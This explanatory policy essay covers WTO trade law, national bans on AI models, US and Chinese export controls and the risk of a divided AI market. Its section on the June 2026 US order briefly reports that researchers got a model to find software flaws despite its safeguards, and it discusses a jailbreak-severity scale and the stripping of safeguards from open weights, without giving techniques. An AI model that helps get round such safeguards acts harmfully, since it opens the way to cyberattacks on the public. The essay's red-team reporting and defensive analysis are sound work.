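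Antigua and Barbuda's experience shows how little a small country can gain from winning. After the United States failed to comply with the 2005 gambling ruling, Antigua asked to impose $3.4 billion a year in trade retaliation. In 2007 arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. They counted only the losses from remote betting on horse races, because the United States could have complied by opening that part of the market alone. A government that had banned an AI service could argue, for instance, that it only had to readmit the service for private use, which would exclude the company's most valuable customers from the calculation.

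Antigua also had no good way to use its award. It has about 100,000 people and relies heavily on American imports, so extra duties on them would have hurt its own shoppers while hardly affecting the United States. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property. Antigua received formal permission in 2013 and considered a website selling American films and music without paying their owners, but never opened one.

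The United States began to withdraw its promise on gambling from its services schedule instead of lifting its restrictions. GATS allows this if a government negotiates compensation, and the United States reached deals with the EU, Canada and Japan that offered access to other services. It could try to withdraw its promise on computer services in the same way to make an AI ban permanent, but it would have to offer much more compensation because far more foreign companies rely on that promise.

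China is large enough for its retaliation to hurt most trading partners, which Naidu notes is rare among developing countries. In a case against the United States, its problem would be getting WTO permission to retaliate, which is still possible when the United States doesn't appeal. The United States let members adopt a 2021 ruling on its duties on Spanish olives. *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports that the EU eventually got permission to retaliate.

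### Compensation for a lawful ban

China could also bring a non-violation claim, which the United States has recommended for disputes over security measures. China would argue that even a lawful ban had impaired the benefits it expected from the US commitment on computer services. If it won, it might get better access for other Chinese services while the ban stayed in place.

No government has ever won a non-violation claim at the WTO, according to *Straight to Rebalancing*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS. The United States lost one in the 1990s, when it argued that Japan's domestic market rules had cancelled out the benefit of lower tariffs on photographic film.

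The main obstacle is that the complainant must show it couldn't reasonably have anticipated the measure when the other government made its promise. China would say that nobody in the 1990s, or when China joined the WTO in 2001, could have foreseen a ban on a chatbot. The United States would answer that the security exception was already in the agreement, so every member knew that a security measure might restrict trade.

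A second difficulty is that non-violation claims apply only to measures that don't conflict with the agreement. As CSIS points out, a panel would have to decide whether a ban was lawful before it could treat the claim as a non-violation case. The United States wants to avoid such a ruling.

For goods, lawyers also disagree about whether the winning country can retaliate if the two sides can't agree on an adjustment. China would be in a better position challenging a ban on a hosted service, because GATS expressly applies the normal rules on compensation and retaliation if talks fail. But a non-violation claim under GATS must rest on a specific commitment, so it would help much less against a ban on weights if no commitment covers them.

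The Biden administration's 2024 proposal would have removed most of these obstacles. Under the terms quoted in *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security* (2024), the complainant would agree not to challenge the security defence. In return, the banning government would not contest the non-violation claim, as long as the complainant hadn't already taken countermeasures. Arbitrators would then calculate the loss, and the complainant could suspend tariff concessions of equal value.

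Under that proposal, China might receive compensation for a DeepSeek ban without proving that the United States had broken a rule. The United States would keep its ban, but having to compensate China could discourage weak security claims. WTO members never adopted the proposal, however, so a non-violation claim would probably fail for now. If it succeeded, the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

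### Why governments often don't sue

WTO members started 13 cases in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). China has recently challenged Indian incentives for car and renewable energy production and Turkish measures on electric cars, and it complained about US chip controls in 2022. A general reluctance to sue therefore doesn't explain its restraint over app and telecom bans.

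China may have several reasons not to bring a complaint. As with the app bans, it would risk an American case over its own blocking. If a panel accepted the American security defence, other governments could copy the ban with more confidence. A Chinese win would narrow an exception that China may want to use itself. The trade at stake is also small compared with car exports or access to advanced chips, where Beijing may prefer to use its bargaining power.

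Raising a trade concern in a WTO council is much cheaper. WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) gives figures for the concerns that members raised in that council between 1995 and May 2026:

| Status by 30 October 2026 | Concerns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 46 | 19% |
| Partly resolved | 39 | 16% |
| Unresolved, or no information | 156 | 65% |
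| Total | 241 | 100% |

The count relies on reports from the members that raised the concerns, so it can miss problems that went away without anyone telling the WTO. It also doesn't show whether raising a concern led to the solution. The figures cover all kinds of goods, while a complaint about a hosted AI service would normally go to the services council. A government can change a confusing label more easily than a ban it has presented to voters as a national-security matter, so the share of complaints resolved would probably be lower than 35 per cent for AI bans.

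China could also retaliate without permission, for example by raising duties, restricting exports of rare earth metals or investigating an American company. WTO rules forbid governments to enforce trade promises on their own like this, but if the United States complained and won, China could appeal into the void too. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the bloc to retaliate against a country that appeals a ruling into the void and won't agree to arbitration.

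Unilateral measures can set off retaliation that harms both sides more than the original ban, so governments often bargain instead. A WTO case can help them bargain even if it never produces a binding ruling. A panel circulated its report on Türkiye's electric car measures in July 2026, but China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked members to postpone a decision on it while they negotiate, most recently until 17 December. In 2023 Australia suspended its case over Chinese barley duties shortly before the expected ruling, in return for a quick review by China, which removed the duties that August. Both countries had joined the MPIA, an interim appeal arrangement, so China couldn't have blocked the ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body.

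### Why companies can't enforce WTO rules in court

DeepSeek couldn't use WTO rules to challenge a ban in an American court. A federal statute prevents companies from using those rules to challenge federal or state laws, though it allows the federal government to sue a state. If Texas banned DeepSeek across the state, only the federal government could sue Texas for breaching WTO rules.

EU courts reach a similar result through case law. In 1999 the Court of Justice held that companies and member states generally can't use WTO rules to overturn EU laws. It reasoned that the WTO leaves governments room to negotiate, for example by offering compensation while a measure stays in place. If European judges struck down every law that broke WTO rules, the EU would lose that freedom while its main trading partners kept it. The court allows narrow exceptions, such as when an EU law was meant to carry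 out a particular WTO obligation.

Winning at the WTO first doesn't help companies much in court either. FIAMM, an Italian battery maker, had to pay higher American duties because the EU had failed to comply with a WTO ruling on bananas. It sued the EU for compensation and lost in 2008. DeepSeek would have to rely on other law, such as free-speech protections in the United States or the principle of proportionality in Europe.

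### Whether rules matter without enforcement

The tax credit case is strong evidence that unenforced rules don't constrain a powerful government. The United States didn't dispute that its credits broke WTO rules. It defended the bonuses only by arguing that they protected public morals from China's unfair trade practices, and the panel rejected that argument. Naidu quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, who thinks environmental defences would have been more plausible but would have required the Trump administration to defend Biden's climate policy. The administration could risk a weak defence because losing had no legal consequences. It responded to the ruling in USTR (2026), promising to "always take necessary measures" to support American jobs and security.

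Other governments seem to value enforceable rules more. In *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members*, Pelc studied countries' trade policies before the MPIA began and concluded that those that joined did so mainly to be able to challenge others. They accepted that others could challenge them in return. Some governments also let rulings stand in disputes outside the MPIA. The EU didn't appeal a 2025 ruling on its treatment of Indonesian palm oil, and the two sides have since agreed on the order of the next steps, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*.

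WTO rules can also affect how governments explain a measure. The tax credit panel looked for moral reasons in the law's history, including remarks by two cabinet secretaries and members of the Senate, and found economic ones. It also considered evidence from China that included an American executive order on AI "dominance", and found that such policies cast doubt on the claim that Americans morally object to all government interference in markets. Lawyers drafting an AI ban now have good reason to keep boasts about American AI out of the official record and to describe specific risks instead.

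Careful wording doesn't prove that trade law is working, because officials also write for their own courts, which can strike down a badly justified ban much faster than the WTO can rule on it. In August 2018, when the WTO's Appellate Body could still hear cases, Australia kept its 5G guidance neutral, while the US Congress named Huawei and ZTE in its purchasing law. The WTO's exemptions for government purchasing covered only part of that law, so Congress risked losing a case but named the Chinese companies anyway.

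## What weak trade rules mean for a divided AI market

Governments can also divide the AI market by stopping their own companies from supplying foreigners. The United States did this for 18 days in June 2026, and China proposed controls of its own in October. WTO rules limit such measures less than they limit import bans, because the main duties on services protect foreign sellers and do little for foreign buyers.

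### The American order on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse by hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners for defensive security work.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version. The order applied worldwide and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Because Anthropic could not screen out foreigners, it switched both versions off for everyone.

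The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and could reproduce Fable's one attack demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get from a Chinese company.

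On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The department lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

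The legal theory behind the order could outlast it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server receives no export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. It said so to companies in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress has been considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, partly on this ground. If the department's theory is right, the department could use the same power against any American company that offers AI over the internet.

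### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) classifies 23 of them as AI technologies, including those for large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and there is no known final list yet.

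The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. The banned group includes the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data and of agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper. The ban would also cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps people find software flaws would be restricted.

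For restricted models, the main test is whether the technology itself leaves China. A commerce ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not.

Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt, which should cover the many Chinese model weights that people abroad have downloaded. A company that wanted to publish restricted technology would need a licence, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically and almost at once. Even so, officials would have a record of each release and could tighten the licensing procedure later.

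| What a foreign customer wants to do | American order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model through an app or programming interface | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Download weights that are already public | Not relevant, because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights | No licence needed |
| Run a closed model on its own servers | Licence needed | Licence needed if the model contains restricted technology |

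Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies, stating the recipient, purpose and expected value. By 22 October, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Beijing has considered going further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July report that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft does not restrict access to hosted services, so a bank in Malaysia could keep using DeepSeek's website and any weights it has already downloaded.

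### Why export bans are hard to challenge

Article XI of GATT generally prohibits export bans on goods as well as import bans, though it lets governments tax exports. In 2014, China lost a case over its export quotas on rare earth metals, partly because of this rule.

The closest test for AI is China's complaint about American controls on advanced chips. China filed it in December 2022, two months after the United States greatly expanded those controls, and had revised it three times by January 2025. The complaint relies on GATT and the agreements on services, investment measures and intellectual property. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) concentrates on the GATT claims.

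China argues that the controls restrict exports in breach of Article XI, because sellers need licences that American officials usually refuse. It also argues that the controls breach the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule, because they presume approval for some exports to other countries. To argue that the real aim is commercial, China quotes an American statute about keeping US "leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing sectors". It adds that the American control list has about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international arrangements.

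Jaffe calls the case "a surprisingly close call", both on whether the controls break GATT and on whether the security exception excuses them. No ruling has found that security-based export controls broke the main GATT duties, and Jaffe finds no legally sound explanation for this. The 1949 vote against Czechoslovakia didn't settle the question. South Korea complained in 2019 after Japan tightened controls on chemicals used to make chips, but dropped the case in 2023 as relations improved.

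On breach, the text seems to favour China more than this history does. A chip is plainly a product, and a licence that officials normally refuse restricts its export. The defence is harder to predict. The United States would probably struggle to show an emergency, as it did in the Hong Kong case, but it could also use the heading on military supply, which doesn't require one. A chip sold to a laboratory that works for China's army fits that heading well, but one sold to a video game company doesn't.

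China's complaint has not reached a panel. Jaffe thinks a decision either way would probably drive at least one of the world's two biggest economies further from the WTO. China also knows that the United States could block a ruling against it by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

A government that withholds a hosted AI service from foreign customers faces even less legal risk. Suppose France had complained that the June order took an American service away from French customers. Market access and national treatment rules protect French services and suppliers in the American market. MFN also protects foreign suppliers, and even if it covered buyers, the order treated those from every foreign country alike.

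France might have had a claim on behalf of a French software company that used Fable 5 in a product it sold to Americans. The order allowed American competitors to keep using the model, so it could have put the French company at a disadvantage in a market that the United States had promised to open. But Anthropic's shutdown cut off the American competitors too.

China's draft would also be hard to challenge where it restricts technology licensing, because TRIPS requires governments to protect intellectual property but doesn't require owners to license it. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times, says the list conforms to international rules. His claim is more doubtful for the solar part of the draft, which covers some manufacturing equipment, because equipment is a good and so falls under Article XI.

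### How divided the market is now

The House Homeland Security Committee reports that American businesses, from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, still use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and competitive with leading American systems. The finding comes from a seven-month investigation in which House committees reviewed documents from three companies and consulted officials, developers and academics. This evidence can explain why companies choose these models, but not what share of companies use them.

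The best-known figures are from 2025 and measure different things. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face counted downloads from the Hugging Face site over the year to August 2025. Chinese models accounted for about 17 per cent and American models for just under 16 per cent. Models made by individuals and informal groups accounted for much of the rest. Download counts can include repeat downloads by the same machine, and they miss copies that people pass on.

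OpenRouter is a company that lets developers send requests to many models. Chinese open models' weekly share of the text processed through it rose from about 1 per cent in late 2024 to almost 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 per cent over the year. These developers already shop around between models, so they probably try new ones more readily than a typical bank or hospital does.

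The division is much clearer by country. In January 2026 Microsoft, which sells competing services, estimated DeepSeek's share of chatbot use at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. It also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, Russia, Belarus or Cuba. DeepSeek's success in those four countries is partly due to a lack of American services, and import rules elsewhere would not change that.

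Computing power for AI is more concentrated than AI use. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 study that found that only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the processors AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 of these cloud regions, and the rest of the world had 52. A separate 2025 estimate puts the United States' share of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters at about three-quarters and China's at about 15 per cent.

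Many governments now want AI of their own. In March 2024, India approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion that pays for shared processors and Indian models. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to develop domestic models. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can train models at the pace of the leaders, because the cost grows two to three and a half times each year. They think it is more realistic for a country to run models on its own servers and control its own data. "Domestic AI" may therefore mean a Chinese or American open model, retrained in the local language and running in a national data centre. Such a country would depend less on foreign servers, but it would still need someone else to publish the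 next model.

### What a split could cost

In 2023 IMF staff estimated that dividing world trade into blocs would reduce world output by 0.2 to 7 per cent. The low figure assumes limited barriers and easy adjustment, and the high one assumes severe barriers and costly adjustment. If countries also stopped sharing technology, some could lose 8 to 12 per cent of their output.

A 2022 study by WTO economists gives a similar upper figure for a world in which trade between an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc almost stops. They assume in their model that countries pick up new ideas through the goods they import, so poorer regions lose the most, up to about 12 per cent of income.

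These figures cover trade in everything from wheat to aircraft. A ban on one company's AI model would cost far less because most users could switch to another. The mechanism in the WTO study also works differently for open models, because an engineer in Kenya can download the weights and read the accompanying paper even if Kenya imports nothing from the developer's country.

A 2025 study by the OECD and the WTO is more relevant to hosted AI, since users have to send data to the supplier's server. It estimated that world output would fall by about 1 per cent if data moved freely only within blocs, and by about 4.5 per cent if every country fully restricted its data flows. Removing all the rules would also lower output by about 1 per cent, because people would trust digital services less. Open data flows with safeguards produced the best result, a gain of almost 2 per cent. The study supports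 targeted privacy rules over broad blocks, but it doesn't estimate the cost of the security risks that governments cite for banning AI models.

### Whether weak rules cause the division

Weak trade rules could plausibly split the AI market. A government that can block a foreign model without a binding penalty has less reason to hold back. The model's home country may respond with its own ban or cut off supplies. Companies would then build separate products for each bloc, and third countries would have to choose between them, especially if they had signed deals to match American restrictions.

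The history of internet controls fits this argument poorly. China blocked Facebook and YouTube in 2009, when the WTO's Appellate Body was working normally and ruled against China over online music. A working appeals body didn't prevent the blocks, partly because no government challenged them at the WTO.

Today's bans also don't depend on how strongly trade rules are enforced. The EU has accepted binding appeals in disputes with China, yet the Commission has proposed excluding high-risk suppliers from 18 critical sectors. The United States can block any ruling by appealing, but it hasn't banned DeepSeek for the general public. Two cases can't prove much, and the EU may soften its proposal because it could lose at the WTO. But most existing bans on Chinese models apply only to government bodies, and WTO rules would allow most of those even with a full set of appeal judges.

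Chip supply probably explains more of the division. Brookings attributes Chinese developers' focus on efficiency partly to their limited access to computing power and capital, and notes that China is trying to build nearly all of the chip supply chain at home. According to an opinion piece from AEI, an American think tank, a Chinese developer reportedly used Chinese chips to train a powerful model released in June. If the report is right, export controls have not kept China from the frontier, but they have given its companies a strong reason to develop separate hardware.

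The United States tightened its chip controls again on 16 November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a rule that limits sales to outside data centres in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The rule also requires new licences for advanced AI chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Washington sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on.

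However, the weakness of trade law also affects chip controls. If China could win a binding ruling against the controls, the United States might have to narrow them or accept retaliation. Weak rules may therefore divide the AI market more by leaving chip controls in place than by allowing bans on models.

Domestic politics and price also affect whether the AI market divides. China controls what its citizens can read, and American politicians can win support by opposing Chinese technology, whatever a WTO panel might decide. In the United States, the lower price of Chinese models mostly works against division because it gives companies a reason to keep using them. Elsewhere, it could strengthen a Chinese bloc if customers can't afford American services.

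The June order gave foreign buyers another reason to look for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that France's president warned that European governments couldn't rely on models that might disappear overnight. An opinion piece from CEPA, an American think tank, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese ones. That is plausible, but 18 days of disruption would not be enough for most companies to rebuild their products.

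Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That risk led Europe, Russia and China to build or revive their own systems (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou), at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Yet an ordinary phone can now use all four systems at once. Governments can pay for duplicate systems without dividing their users, and a company that can switch easily between American, Chinese and European models would likewise not be confined to one of them.

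Open weights also make it hard to divide the market completely. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 it had largely removed the restrictions. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop the spread of advanced AI either.

A ban may also lead people to use the models secretly. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey covered company rules, and a national law with penalties might deter more people.

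Copying protects access only to existing models, so foreign users still depend on Beijing letting its companies publish new ones. Third countries face a similar problem with hardware. A company in Jakarta can run Chinese weights on American chips today, but under the November rule it may need Washington's approval to buy its next advanced chips. The United States could use those licences to discourage the use of Chinese models, even if Indonesia never banned them.

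### Ways to make bans narrower

Several proposals would keep some restrictions but aim them at specific risks. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining controls at several points, including limits on the computing power available for training and on access to finished models. Mayer Brown suggests the Commerce Department could publish technical thresholds so that developers know which abilities concern it. That would be better than a private letter to one company, but no single threshold covers every risk. Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power, so a rule based on the size of a training run would not cover it.

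Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale asks four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

These criteria apply equally to developers from any country. According to Anthropic, the June jailbreak would have scored low on the first question because other models could do the same things.

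The scale is harder to apply to open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing so for Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. A neutral rule against models with removable safeguards would therefore also cover American open models, including ones that the committees want the government to promote. If Washington exempted those, China could argue that the rule was really about nationality.

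Limits by sector are easier to defend than a total ban, but they can affect products outside the sectors they cover. A software company that serves both power stations and restaurants might remove a Chinese model from all its products to avoid maintaining two versions. A government could reduce this effect by restricting only the systems that control equipment, so that a power company could still use the model to translate manuals.

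Shared testing could help countries that don't want to choose a side. If American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a model together and published the results, Malaysia could use them without copying an American ban. Britain and the United States already test Chinese models together, and they don't need the developer's cooperation when the weights are public. Testing closed models requires more trust. Anthropic has promised to give the US government early access to some models, but persuading a Chinese developer to do the same would be hard.

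In September 2026, China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. That could let one government warn the other about a dangerous flaw, although neither is likely to share its best hacking tests. Gomes proposes a more ambitious system, with an international body similar to the nuclear watchdog IAEA and chips that can verify how people use them. The two rivals would have to agree on inspections, and a great many existing chips lack this feature.

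Notice periods would reduce the damage from sudden restrictions. The November chip rule gives companies with pending or ongoing sales 90 days to get new licences, whereas the June order took effect immediately. A government can't always wait, because a delay could give hackers time to exploit a dangerous flaw. Notice would also undermine a ban on model weights, since people could download copies before it began. Notice makes more sense for a hosted service that a government distrusts but doesn't consider an immediate threat, because customers would have time to move their data and test another model.

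Anthropic wants any power to block models to follow a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could require officials to review each restriction after a fixed period and either renew it or let it lapse. A developer can fix a security flaw before the review, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't change the laws of its home country. If a ban is based on those laws, officials would have to consider whether separate ownership, local hosting or a narrower ban could now address the risk.
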